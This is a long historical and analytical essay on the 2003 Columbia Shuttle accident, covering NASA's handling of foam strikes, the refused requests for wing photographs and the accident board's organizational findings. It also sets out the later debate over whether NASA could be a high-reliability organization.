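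NASA's paperwork made it easier to keep flying without fixing the foam. After a serious fault, managers opened an "in-flight anomaly", which somebody had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. The first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp was in June 1983, and NASA closed that anomaly after repairing the orbiter, without dealing with the foam. In March 1992 it launched a Shuttle for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. That June a 26-by-10-inch piece came off the ramp, and the orbiter returned with the largest area of tile damage yet. One office called this an "accepted risk", meaning a known threat that NASA could not completely eliminate. Another said it was not a safety issue. Ten years later managers were still using both descriptions.

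Earlier flights had shown signs that debris strikes could be more dangerous. In December 1988 material from a booster's nose hit Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The exposed spot happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the heat might otherwise have burned through. In 1992 an object gouged one of the reinforced carbon-carbon panels that protected the front edges of the wings, where temperatures on re-entry exceeded 2,300°F. NASA attributed the damage to orbital debris. In a 1990 risk analysis, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that failed tiles would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000. The analysis did not cover the carbon panels, one of which failed on Columbia.

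### STS-112 and the next readiness review

On 7 October 2002, during Atlantis flight STS-112, a 12-inch piece of the ramp came off and gouged the insulation near the base of a booster. The group that studied launch film recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier ramp loss that it knew of. A meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle programme manager, decided against it. Dittemore instead gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next Shuttle flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight, so NASA launched both STS-113 and Columbia without knowing the cause.

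In charts he presented at the flight readiness review for STS-113, the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, stated that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue" and that the orbiter had come through 112 flights without dangerous damage from it. He also stated, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The safety office at NASA headquarters estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramps would shed no foam on the next flight. It had counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, and had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 per cent.

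The figure of 112 flights was misleading too, because most of those flights provided no evidence of what a large piece of foam could do. NASA knew of only four flights on which the ramp had shed a large piece. By the same calculation as for the Shuttle's four test flights, four harmless losses are compatible with a chance of up to 53 per cent that the next will do serious damage.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the charts, and the meeting agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk". That description was more honest, but NASA launched STS-113 without changing the tank. The launch was at night, so nobody knows whether the tank's ramp lost foam. The documents for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the problem, because it had been classified as an "action" and the rules required a discussion only of open anomalies.

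### The deadline of 19 February 2004

The meetings about STS-112 took place under growing pressure from the International Space Station's schedule. The station was badly over budget in 2001, and NASA had to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. A task force proposed limiting the Shuttle to four station flights a year. Planners rearranged the flights to fit and scheduled the launch of Node 2, the module that would complete the station's American core, for 19 February 2004. By all accounts the date was realistic at first.

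In the summer of 2002 technical faults grounded the Shuttles and used up much of the spare time in the schedule, but the launch date for Node 2 stayed fixed. NASA had to make ten flights in less than 16 months. Each month the Shuttle and station managers briefed the administrator, Sean O'Keefe, and typically spent more than half their slides on how many days of margin remained. Staff looked for more days by planning to work through the winter holidays, cutting back some tests and adding a third shift. Managers also decided to convert Columbia for station flights as soon as it came back. Even so, in December they told O'Keefe that Node 2 would probably launch one or two months late.

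The deadline gave managers a reason to classify the foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly. If NASA had held STS-113 beyond early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and the launch of Node 2 would have been delayed. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of their staff said they felt it. One worker said that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". The board believed the staff, but concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions.

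### The strike and the team that studied it

On the morning of Friday 17 January, film analysts at Marshall noticed the strike. One tracking camera had lost sight of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing, so the analysts could not see exactly where the foam had hit. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb. Bob Page, who chaired their working group, made the first of three requests for military pictures of the wing in orbit, asking Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, to obtain them.

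Managers were much less worried. By that afternoon, before anyone had done an analysis, a manager at United Space Alliance had written that the carbon panels were "extremely resilient". Senior people at the company and NASA agreed that the matter could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team, co-led by Rodney Rocha of Johnson Space Center and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. United Space Alliance had classed the strike as "out of family", or outside previous experience. In such cases, NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a direct link to Shuttle managers. Nobody gave the group that status. The team knew only that managers expected its results by 24 January. No manager directed its work or discussed its assumptions, and it had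 no obvious person to ask for help.

### The Crater model

To estimate the damage to the tiles, a Boeing engineer used an equation called Crater:

*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *r*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *R*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, and *r* is its density. *V* is the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *R* are the tile's strength and density.

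Engineers had adapted the Crater equation from one for micrometeoroids and checked it by firing small projectiles at single tiles. The largest projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The team's highest estimate for the volume of the piece that hit Columbia was 640 times that, and the board later settled on 400 times. Crater had been validated only for diameters up to 2 inches, and the debris in the analysis measured 6 inches.

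Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team set this result aside because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests used small projectiles, so they could not show that the model would also overestimate damage from a piece hundreds of times larger. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved the work to Houston from a more experienced group in California, and he did not consult that group.

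For the carbon panels, the team used a similar method that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the possible paths the team calculated, the foam hit a carbon panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some members were uneasy about this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

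### Three requests for photographs

The second request came on Tuesday 21 January, when Bob White of United Space Alliance, which had employees on the team, asked Lambert Austin, the head of the Shuttle's systems integration office at Johnson, how to get pictures. Austin phoned the Defense Department to find out. That afternoon the whole team agreed that it needed pictures, and Rocha made the third request in an email to Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Because Rocha had used his own department's chain of command instead of the mission's, Shuttle managers thought the engineers would find the pictures interesting but did not need them.

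The next morning Hale acted on Page's request and phoned a military representative, and staff at US Strategic Command began looking for suitable instruments. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, about the effort to get pictures. Ham asked several senior people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said they did not. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, which ended both Page's attempt and White's. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that it wanted pictures. Shack told Rocha that the orbiter's managers were not seeking outside help, and the team took this as a final refusal.

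Madera had heard that managers would consider only a "mandatory" need. The engineers could not demonstrate one, because they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

Ham was concerned that turning Columbia to show its wing would interrupt the experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. Managers thought the pictures would be too coarse, though none of them had the security clearance to know how much detail military instruments could capture.

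NASA had another chance to get pictures of Columbia on 29 January, when officials discussed a military offer to take them. William Readdy, the head of space flight, accepted on condition that taking them did not interfere with the mission. He set that condition because the mission management team had already found no danger, and nobody took any pictures. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that NASA did not use the offer because of bureaucracy.

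### What the mission management team heard

The mission management team was supposed to meet every day, but it met only five times during the sixteen-day flight. When it first discussed the strike, on 21 January, Ham wanted to know how NASA had justified flying after STS-112. She was also helping to manage the next launch, which a new foam problem could delay. She looked up the charts and emailed Dittemore that the rationale, which had been accepted at a review they both attended, "was lousy then and still is".

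On 22 January she asked Austin and another manager whether foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, expected a shallow gouge across two or three tiles. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, but nobody seems to have asked what his expertise covered.

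The Debris Assessment Team presented its results at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its test data, but concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the crew. An hour later, McCormack summarized this for the mission management team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis did not predict a burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant "no catastrophic damage", and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked how the engineers had reached their answer, and the minutes omitted the discussion. A flight director had already told Columbia's commander, Rick Husband, that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

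The engineers had not formally contradicted their managers. After checking one remaining case, Rocha himself wrote on 26 January that there was no safety issue. Most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to prove that the pictures were mandatory.

### Panel 8 and the impact test

On 1 February hot gas entered Columbia's left wing through a hole in the eighth carbon panel from the body. An earlier analysis had predicted that an orbiter could survive a hole there up to a quarter of an inch across. The gas burned through the wing's front spar and melted the aluminium inside. As the wing deformed, the control system fired thrusters to keep the orbiter pointing forwards, until they could no longer do so.

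At first Dittemore still doubted that foam could have been responsible. In July 2003 investigators at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas used a compressed-gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel 8 taken from Atlantis. The block hit at about 530 miles per hour and broke a hole roughly 16 inches across. In the findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that the panels were much tougher than their specification required, but that impacts like the one on Columbia could still break them.

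The test showed only that foam could have made the hole. The case that it did is very strong because Columbia's recorded sensor readings and the pattern of heat damage on the wreckage independently pointed to the same part of the wing.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

The board asked NASA to study what it could have done if it had discovered the damage early. The study assumed that unclear pictures would have led to a spacewalk on the fifth day that would have found the hole. The crew would then have rested more to breathe out less carbon dioxide, so that the canisters that removed it from the cabin air would have lasted until 15 February.

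NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a launch on 1 March. With crews working around the clock, it could have launched Atlantis by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, leaving five days to reach Columbia. Four astronauts would have flown up, transferred Columbia's seven astronauts by spacewalk and brought them home. NASA judged this challenging but feasible, though it would have had to accept that the same kind of foam might hit Atlantis.

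The alternative was for the crew to fill the hole with scraps of metal, hold them in place with a bag of frozen water, and bail out before landing. NASA rated this high risk even assuming the hole was only six inches wide. If the real hole was as large as the one in the impact test, the repair would have been even less likely to work.

A rescue depended on confirming serious damage before the seventh day of the flight, and NASA cancelled the request for pictures on that day. If Hale had acted on Page's request at once, there might have been just enough time. Everything would still have had to go right, so the study does not show that the managers' decision caused the seven deaths, though it does show they were wrong to assume nothing could be done.

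### Compared with Challenger

Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA had come to accept a fault that its own requirements did not allow, and had played down a serious warning. Challenger's warning was the cold launch of January 1985, a year before the accident, while Columbia's was STS-112, which flew only three months before Columbia's last flight. Both times the burden of proof fell on the engineers who saw a danger. But Thiokol's engineers had left a record of growing alarm about the seals, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no such record about foam.

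Columbia differed from Challenger most in what people could have found out. On the night before Challenger's launch, nobody could have produced flight data on O-rings that cold. Columbia was in orbit for more than two weeks after the foam damaged it, and pictures might have shown the damage. The engineers lacked that data because managers had declined to collect it.

The choice was also easier in one respect, because a manager could have approved the Debris Assessment Team's request without accepting that the foam was dangerous. The team wanted only images of the wing, whereas Thiokol's engineers had wanted NASA to postpone Challenger's launch.

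### What managers could reasonably have known

Because we know about the hole, we can easily judge Ham and her colleagues too harshly. Foam had hit orbiters for 22 years without killing anyone, a specialist they trusted had reassured them, and the engineers themselves found no threat in their analysis. As Furniss reported, no one knows whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

Mission managers could have seen at the time that the analysis was weak. By 22 January they could have known that the strike was unusually large, that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit, and that the wing's carbon panels were vulnerable. Ham had already rejected the argument for flying with foam loss. If she had asked Rocha or Madera, she would have learned that the people doing the analysis wanted pictures.

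Even a manager who thought serious damage unlikely had good reason to get pictures of the wing. Suppose the chance of fatal damage was only 1 in 100, the chance that pictures would reveal it was one half, and the chance of then rescuing the crew was also one half. Taking the pictures would have offered a 1 in 400 chance of saving seven people, and would have interrupted the experiments only briefly. These numbers are illustrative, but managers would have needed extraordinary confidence in the wing to justify not taking the pictures.

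NASA's longer failure, which is harder to excuse, was that it had never fired a large block of foam at a carbon panel. It could have run this test at any time since 1981, and the investigators ran it within six months of the accident.

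## How the Columbia board used the two theories

About two weeks after the accident, Hal Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, read Diane Vaughan's book on Challenger. According to *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan 2006), he decided before the board had all its members that much of its report should deal with social causes.

The board wrote that many investigators find the "widget" that broke and the person closest to it, then redesign the part and retrain or replace the person, which leaves everyone wrongly believing that the problem is solved. It therefore looked beyond the foam and concluded that NASA's culture and structure had "as much to do with this accident". The organizational causes it listed included the compromises that had won approval for the Shuttle, years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and a habit of relying on past success instead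 of testing. The Rogers Commission had examined several of these matters in 1986, but Vaughan points out in *NASA Cultures* that the commission ranked human decisions below the technical failure, as a "contributing cause".

Political pressure also encouraged the wider inquiry. In April, Gehman said lawmakers had made it clear that they expected broad changes in NASA's structure (Harwood, 2003, *Board to revamp NASA management organization*). The board therefore knew what kind of remedy Congress wanted months before it finished its analysis.

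The board gave NASA's culture the same weight as the foam strike, which is hard to defend as a measurement. Investigators could fire a block of foam at a wing panel and examine the hole, but they had no such test for culture, so the board had to rely on comparisons.

### What the board took from each theory

The board consulted Karl Weick, Karlene Roberts, Howard McCurdy and Vaughan, among others. It wrote that neither high-reliability theory nor normal accident theory was "entirely appropriate for understanding this accident", but it used each for a different purpose.

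The board used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA should have. In that culture, people believe they can prevent serious accidents. They learn from their own and others' mistakes, and they know when to settle a problem locally and when to send it up the hierarchy. The board reasoned that managers who think accidents are inevitable may accept known risks that they could remove. This is a good practical reason to want NASA's managers to believe the theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

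The board took from normal accident theory the idea that every extra alarm, backup or review makes a system more complex, and that the added parts can interact in ways nobody planned. It therefore warned NASA not to put "blind faith" in these safeguards or assume that one more would help. It did not adopt Charles Perrow's more drastic remedies.

The board described high-reliability theory as working from the bottom up, so that a system is reliable if each component is. The Berkeley researchers had found nearly the opposite on aircraft carriers, where crews expected individual mistakes and listened for them.

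The two lessons are also in tension. The board criticized NASA for losing its second and third checks, but also for trusting layers of panels and procedures that had given false confidence before both accidents. One way to reconcile these criticisms is to judge each check by what it adds. An inspector with separate information and the power to refuse approval adds protection, while a fourth committee looking at the same charts mostly adds complexity. The board never stated this test, but most of its evidence fits it.

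### The yardstick

The board chose six traits from the literature and held the Shuttle programme up against them.

The board first considered NASA's commitment to a safety culture. NASA officials had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam strike but had mostly listened and agreed. Their positions made it hard to do more. The Shuttle programme manager had only one safety staff member. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on Shuttle safety, and before each launch had to give an independent assessment of work he or she had overseen. The board imagined a manager saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody could have proved this without photographs, so the demand would probably have led NASA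 to obtain them.

Reliable organizations can also switch between central and local control. NASA had detailed central rules for launches and flights, and its mission controllers were very good at solving problems that the rules did not cover. After the foam strike, engineers at four centres started work without waiting for orders, which the board took as a sign that NASA's old technical culture had survived. But the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who analysed the strike, had a vague charter and hardly any direct contact with the mission management team. The board considered this the most compelling reason communication was so poor.

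The third trait was communication, for which the evidence is most detailed. When NASA withdrew its first request for military pictures, it apologized to the Defense Department for not using "proper channels" and promised to prevent a repeat. Engineers at Langley Research Center in Virginia worried about how the damage might affect the landing and arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with a burst tyre. Their emails never reached the mission management team. When reporters later asked why they had not told the Shuttle's managers, the engineers answered that people "need to stick to their expertise".

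The Debris Assessment Team's own briefing lost much of its content as it was passed up to senior managers. It took 40 minutes even after cuts, and the mission management team then spent about three minutes on the subject. Edward Tufte, who had criticized the Challenger engineers' charts, examined one of the slides. Its title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", seemed to offer reassurance about the tiles but referred to the choice of test models. The foam's size, hundreds of times that of the pieces in the tests, appeared only at the bottom of the slide. The slide used "significant" and "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

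The board's fourth trait was a refusal to oversimplify. NASA's managers had reduced foam strikes to a maintenance problem, and their record-keeping made that view hard to correct. The main problem database included only the strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies, so it understated the trend. After Challenger, NASA had also begun sorting problems into "in-family" and "out-of-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Familiar problems then got less attention, even when they violated the Shuttle's requirements. The board suspected that the Challenger accident had also led managers to focus narrowly on the engines and boosters as sources of danger during the climb.

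The fifth item, conditioning by success, was a fault to avoid. The board borrowed a phrase from Scott Sagan, writing that the programme had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success". Because earlier strikes had led only to repairs, managers were not unduly alarmed by one unlike any they had seen. They had no simple contingency plans for a re-entry emergency and were convinced, without any study, that nothing could be done.

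The board turned last to redundancy, by which it meant people as well as equipment. Its best example concerned Crater, the equation that Boeing's engineers used to estimate tile damage. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, the Shuttle programme predicted that moving Boeing's work from California to Houston would increase the risk to flights until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. That flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from the California group.

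These findings are damning, but an investigator who knows the outcome could find breaches of six such broad traits in almost any large organization. A better test is whether the same managers behaved differently when other parts failed, and they did. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and over cracked balls in a tie-rod assembly. Vaughan reports that the board's investigators deliberately studied such cases. The board concluded that managers acted because those faults were obviously connected to losing the vehicle, whereas foam and O-ring damage gave weak or mixed signals. If that is right, NASA's culture was worst at handling ambiguous problems rather than careless in general.

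### A vehicle that was never operational

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle "is not now, nor has it ever been, an operational vehicle". In its chapter on the future, the board extended this to all human spaceflight, which it wrote "must be viewed as a developmental activity". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had told NASA much the same about the Shuttle in 1985, as had the reviewers of 1990 and 1999.

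The board also explained how the mistake did harm. On an operational schedule, NASA gave time and money to the faults that seemed able to destroy a Shuttle and left the rest for later. Engineers were working on repairs for the O-ring joint and the foam when the accidents happened, but nobody treated the work as urgent. The Shuttle's experimental nature added to the problem, because every flight produced so many anomalies that one more did not look like a warning. Calling the vehicle developmental would therefore not have been enough, because NASA would also have needed time to investigate faults that were probably harmless. The board admitted that the space station would probably keep the Shuttle tied to a schedule.

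This finding fits poorly with the board's standards, because the board took them largely from the Berkeley studies of mature organizations and applied them to a developmental vehicle.

### Three organizations to copy

The board looked for models among organizations with dangerous technology and strong independent checks. NASA had already begun to do the same through an exchange with the Navy's submarine programmes, which its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had set up. The exchange produced an interim report in December 2002, a month before Columbia's launch.

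Naval Reactors, run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors on American warships from design to disposal. The board credited it with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reason for every technical requirement. Contractors must put recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed reports, not slides. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers must supply the criticism themselves. Since 1996 the programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training for its engineers. At a public hearing in April 2003, a board member asked Vaughan whether NASA had invited her to speak after her book came out, and she said that NASA had never called.

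SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent flooding in submarines, began two months after the Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy restricted each boat's depth and manoeuvres until it completed a new certification. SUBSAFE's managers rarely grant waivers. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the organization responsible for that requirement and a separate organization that verifies compliance.

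The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its technical staff of about 2,200 includes engineers who follow each launch from design requirements to post-launch analysis, using their own laboratories, and send the Air Force a formal letter when they judge the vehicle ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for expendable rockets under this system, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

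The board briefly acknowledged that these organizations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission, but the differences matter more than it suggested. The Navy had gone 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, which demonstrates safety because it puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. The Shuttle had flown 113 times, too few to demonstrate a comparably low risk per flight even without an accident. The board also compared the nuclear fleet's 127 million miles with the Shuttle's 420 million. That comparison favours the Shuttle, but distance is a poor measure when the danger is concentrated at launch and re-entry.

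Navy ships of one class share a reactor design, so engineers can apply what they learn on one ship to the others. NASA had a handful of orbiters that each flew a few times a year at most. The Navy could also keep a submarine near the surface when its safety was in doubt, and a Shuttle launch has no equivalent of a shallow dive. However, the Navy's nuclear safety programme began with Nautilus, its first nuclear-powered warship. The programme's clean record therefore includes years when the technology was new, so the technology's maturity alone cannot explain it.

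The launch figures are weaker evidence. They came from the Aerospace Corporation's own briefing, and the board did not show that the two groups flew comparable rockets. A group with more new designs would probably have more failures whoever checked them. The Shuttle's two accidents in 113 flights gave it a failure rate of 1.8 per cent, lower than that of the rockets the board used as an example. NASA had to aim for a lower rate because the Shuttle's failures killed people, but the figures do not show how much an independent review would have helped.

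The comparisons do show that large engineering organizations can give technical staff real power over managers and still complete their missions. Several of the practices, such as written reports and teaching from past accidents, also require few resources and don't depend on having a fleet of identical machines.

### History as cause

Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission, told her colleagues on the new board that she heard "echoes" of Challenger. The board developed the comparison in Chapter 8, "History As Cause", most of which Vaughan wrote.

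In that chapter the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced both accidents through three levels: budget decisions in Washington, the cuts and contracting that followed at NASA, and the normalization of deviance among engineers. The engineers' body of experience stretched like "an elastic waistband" to fit each worse case, and the readiness reviews approved the result. Even the reforms after Challenger contributed to the Columbia accident, because people thought an agency that had changed so much must be safe.

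The most persuasive passage compares the two final decisions. Thirty-four people in three places discussed Challenger's O-rings in one evening, following the formal habits of a readiness review. Many more people discussed Columbia's wing, informally and over days. Yet both times the burden of proof was on the worried engineers, who eventually fell silent. Neither more procedure nor more informality would have been a remedy by itself. The board also warned that NASA could not solve its problems by moving or retiring people, though it insisted that individuals remained accountable for their actions.

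The board's documents and interviews support much of the parallel between Challenger and Columbia, but Chapter 8 is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because the people who chose what to compare expected to find that parallel. Gehman had adopted her ideas early, and when she joined the staff in Washington in June, her terms were already in the drafts. She still had to argue for them, because the Air Force safety specialists drafting the chapter on organizational causes leaned towards explanations based on individual leadership and learning, while she pressed for structure and culture. She had also looked for differences between the accidents. In her April testimony she pointed out that NASA had defined tile damage as a maintenance matter before the first Shuttle flew, and at that time she had no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia.

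### A separate technical authority

The board considered three options. The first was for NASA to improve its policies and procedures, which the board thought worthwhile but too limited. The second was to ground the Shuttle as too risky. The board rejected this because it supported continued human spaceflight and did not consider the vehicle "inherently unsafe". It chose the third option, which was to change who held power over the technology.

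The Shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers to those requirements. The Rogers Commission had tried to balance that power with a safety office. The board thought this was not enough, because safety staff who cannot do their own analysis must either approve the programme's work or argue against people who know more. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who control the technical requirements are also responsible for safety.

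The board therefore recommended a technical authority, an office outside the programme's chain of command that would control the technical requirements. Only this office could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each vehicle was ready to launch.

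The board's plan might have changed how NASA handled the foam. Engineers with no schedule to keep would have decided whether the foam loss on STS-112 was an in-flight anomaly. The benefit during Columbia's flight is less certain, because their listed duties did not include ordering photographs or overruling the mission management team.

The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own money and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff, as the Rogers Commission had wanted. It further recommended that NASA reorganize the office that was supposed to integrate the Shuttle's parts, because that office covered everything except the orbiter. No office had continuous responsibility for both the tank that shed the foam and the orbiter that the foam struck.

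In Chapter 8, the board itself raised an objection that follows from normal accident theory. Changes that make an organization more complex can create new ways for it to fail, and errors become more likely at first while old and new habits compete. This is less of a concern with the technical authority because it would take powers away from the programme instead of adding another review of the same charts. But it would also create a new boundary, and people on each side might assume that the other side had checked.

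The board gave much less guidance on how to change a culture. Vaughan later called its directions vague, and found that NASA's leaders, most of them engineers by training, thought the idea of changing a culture was "fuzzy". The board foresaw that the drive for change after the accident would fade. It asked NASA to produce a detailed plan for the technical authority before the Shuttle flew again, and to report to Congress every year on its progress.

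## The dispute over whether NASA could be a high-reliability organization, 2004–2009

The Columbia board had measured NASA against organizations that run mature technology, even though it insisted that the Shuttle had never matured. Arjen Boin, a public administration scholar, and Paul Schulman, one of the early researchers on high reliability, thought this was a basic mistake. They argued in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008) that the board had misread and misapplied the research. They concluded that NASA, in its human spaceflight programmes, "has never been, nor could it be, a high-reliability organization".

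### The wrong standard

Their argument begins with the organizations that the early researchers had studied. These ran a technology they knew well, and their overriding duty was to prevent one class of failure. The staff of a nuclear plant, for example, know what a meltdown is and what tends to lead to one, and they will shut down the reactor to avoid it. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013), which builds on the 2008 argument, lists what such organizations have in common: technical competence, a culture of care, a clear idea of the events they must preclude, procedures for precluding them, and a hierarchy that can loosen into teams in an emergency.

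NASA met neither condition. Its engineers were still learning how the Shuttle behaved, and it could rule out the loss of a crew only by not launching one. Under a nuclear plant's standard, NASA could not have put two astronauts on the Shuttle's first flight in 1981 or sent Apollo 8 around the Moon. If Boin and Schulman are right, NASA had never been a high-reliability organization, and the board judged it by a standard that no agency with its job could meet.

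The point about technology is hard to rebut. Under Karlene Roberts's test, which Dulac and colleagues quote, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. At nine flights a year, its best rate, the Shuttle would have needed more than 1,100 years to reach 10,000 flights. Dulac and colleagues think the test is too easy to pass, because one can imagine a disaster at every second of a dangerous activity. But if each flight counts as one chance to fail, NASA could never have passed it.

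The point about overriding duty is more doubtful. Todd La Porte, of the original Berkeley group, wrote a chapter on NASA for the agency's history series. According to the editors' summary in *NASA Cultures*, he held that reliable organizations must pursue production as hard as safety, and that a Shuttle that never launches is also a failure. Aircraft carriers have to launch planes too. On La Porte's account, NASA's need to fly would not disqualify it as a high-reliability organization, but its lack of knowledge about the Shuttle might.

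Another question is whether the label applies to a whole organization or only to part of it. The Berkeley group studied flight operations on an aircraft carrier. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume from the same field, distinguishes these from the ship's other work, such as navigation, weapons handling and housing six thousand people. Nobody showed that the whole ship was highly reliable, let alone the Navy. Similarly, the people who tested the Shuttle's flight software, whom Feynman had admired, may have worked much like a flight deck crew even though NASA as a whole did not.

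### Seeking reliability while accepting risk

Boin and Schulman proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization, one that works hard at reliability but accepts some stated risk for the sake of its mission. A single accident therefore does not prove that such an organization has failed, and it should be judged on how well it decides which risks to take.

NASA already had a formal process for accepting risks, and both the burned O-rings and the foam had been through it. Boin and van Eeten explain that if engineers could not remove a hazard before launch, they had to supply an "engineering rationale" for flying with it. At a minimum, a reliability-seeking organization would also have to estimate the risk before the flight, state how uncertain the estimate was, name the person who accepted the risk, and decide in advance what new evidence would end the acceptance.

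NASA's treatment of foam loss falls short even of Boin and Schulman's gentler standard. Managers called foam loss an accepted risk, but they relied on a miscounted estimate, and nobody had decided how large a piece would require them to reconsider the risk. Under that standard, NASA could have flown an experimental vehicle, but this does little to excuse how managers handled the foam strike on Columbia.

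### How many of the traits did NASA have?

Boin and van Eeten checked NASA against their list of high-reliability traits and found many, though not all, of them. Its engineers were very able, many of them knew the astronauts personally, and NASA had often delayed launches. They doubted only whether the Shuttle programme had kept the flexibility that saved Apollo 13. Casler (2014), in *Revisiting NASA as a High Reliability Organization*, used a model with ten dimensions and found that NASA resembled a high-reliability organization only in the complexity and risk of its operations. These conflicting results suggest that the traits are too loosely defined to classify an organization, since an observer can count NASA's launch delays as evidence of a culture of reliability and its refusal to photograph Columbia's wing as evidence against one.

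If NASA did have most of the traits of a high-reliability organization, they were not enough. Boin and van Eeten blame a gap in its procedures, which gave no weight to a respected engineer's doubt unless data supported it. They compare NASA with the operator of California's electricity grid, which kept most of the power on when the market broke down in 2000 and 2001. On some mornings the operator had scheduled 32,000 megawatts against a forecast demand of 42,000. Its staff brought planners into the control room, adapted planning models to give immediate answers, and illegally phoned power companies off the record to persuade them to generate more. Reserves fell to 1.5 per cent or less on 38 occasions, when the rules required 7, and one shift manager attributed a narrow escape to a "sheer stroke of luck".

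The comparison is suggestive, but it makes NASA's procedures look better than they were. Boin and van Eeten describe the process before both accidents as neat and orderly. During Columbia's flight, however, the engineers studying the foam strike never received the formal status that NASA's rules prescribed, and the mission management team skipped most of its daily meetings. The two settings also differ because grid operators learn within moments whether an adjustment has worked, while Shuttle managers could be wrong about foam for twenty years without finding out.

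On doubts without data, Boin and van Eeten cite an essay by Roger Dunbar and Raghu Garud in *Organization at the Limit* (2005), a collection on the Columbia accident edited by William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun. Dunbar and Garud argue that NASA was working in two modes at once, exploring an uncertain vehicle and delivering flights on schedule. A strange foam strike is something to investigate in the first mode but a repair job in the second until somebody proves otherwise, so the film of the strike had no settled meaning. This fits January 2003 well, when the contractor classed the strike as outside previous experience while managers went on treating foam as maintenance. The diagnosis is also more useful than saying that NASA was not a high-reliability organization, because it shows that somebody has to decide which mode applies when the evidence is unclear.

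### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the terms of the debate, arguing that both theories confuse reliability with safety. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, says she helped write the Columbia report. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses and is a property of the whole system, so knowing how reliable a valve is does not establish whether it is safe in a particular plant.

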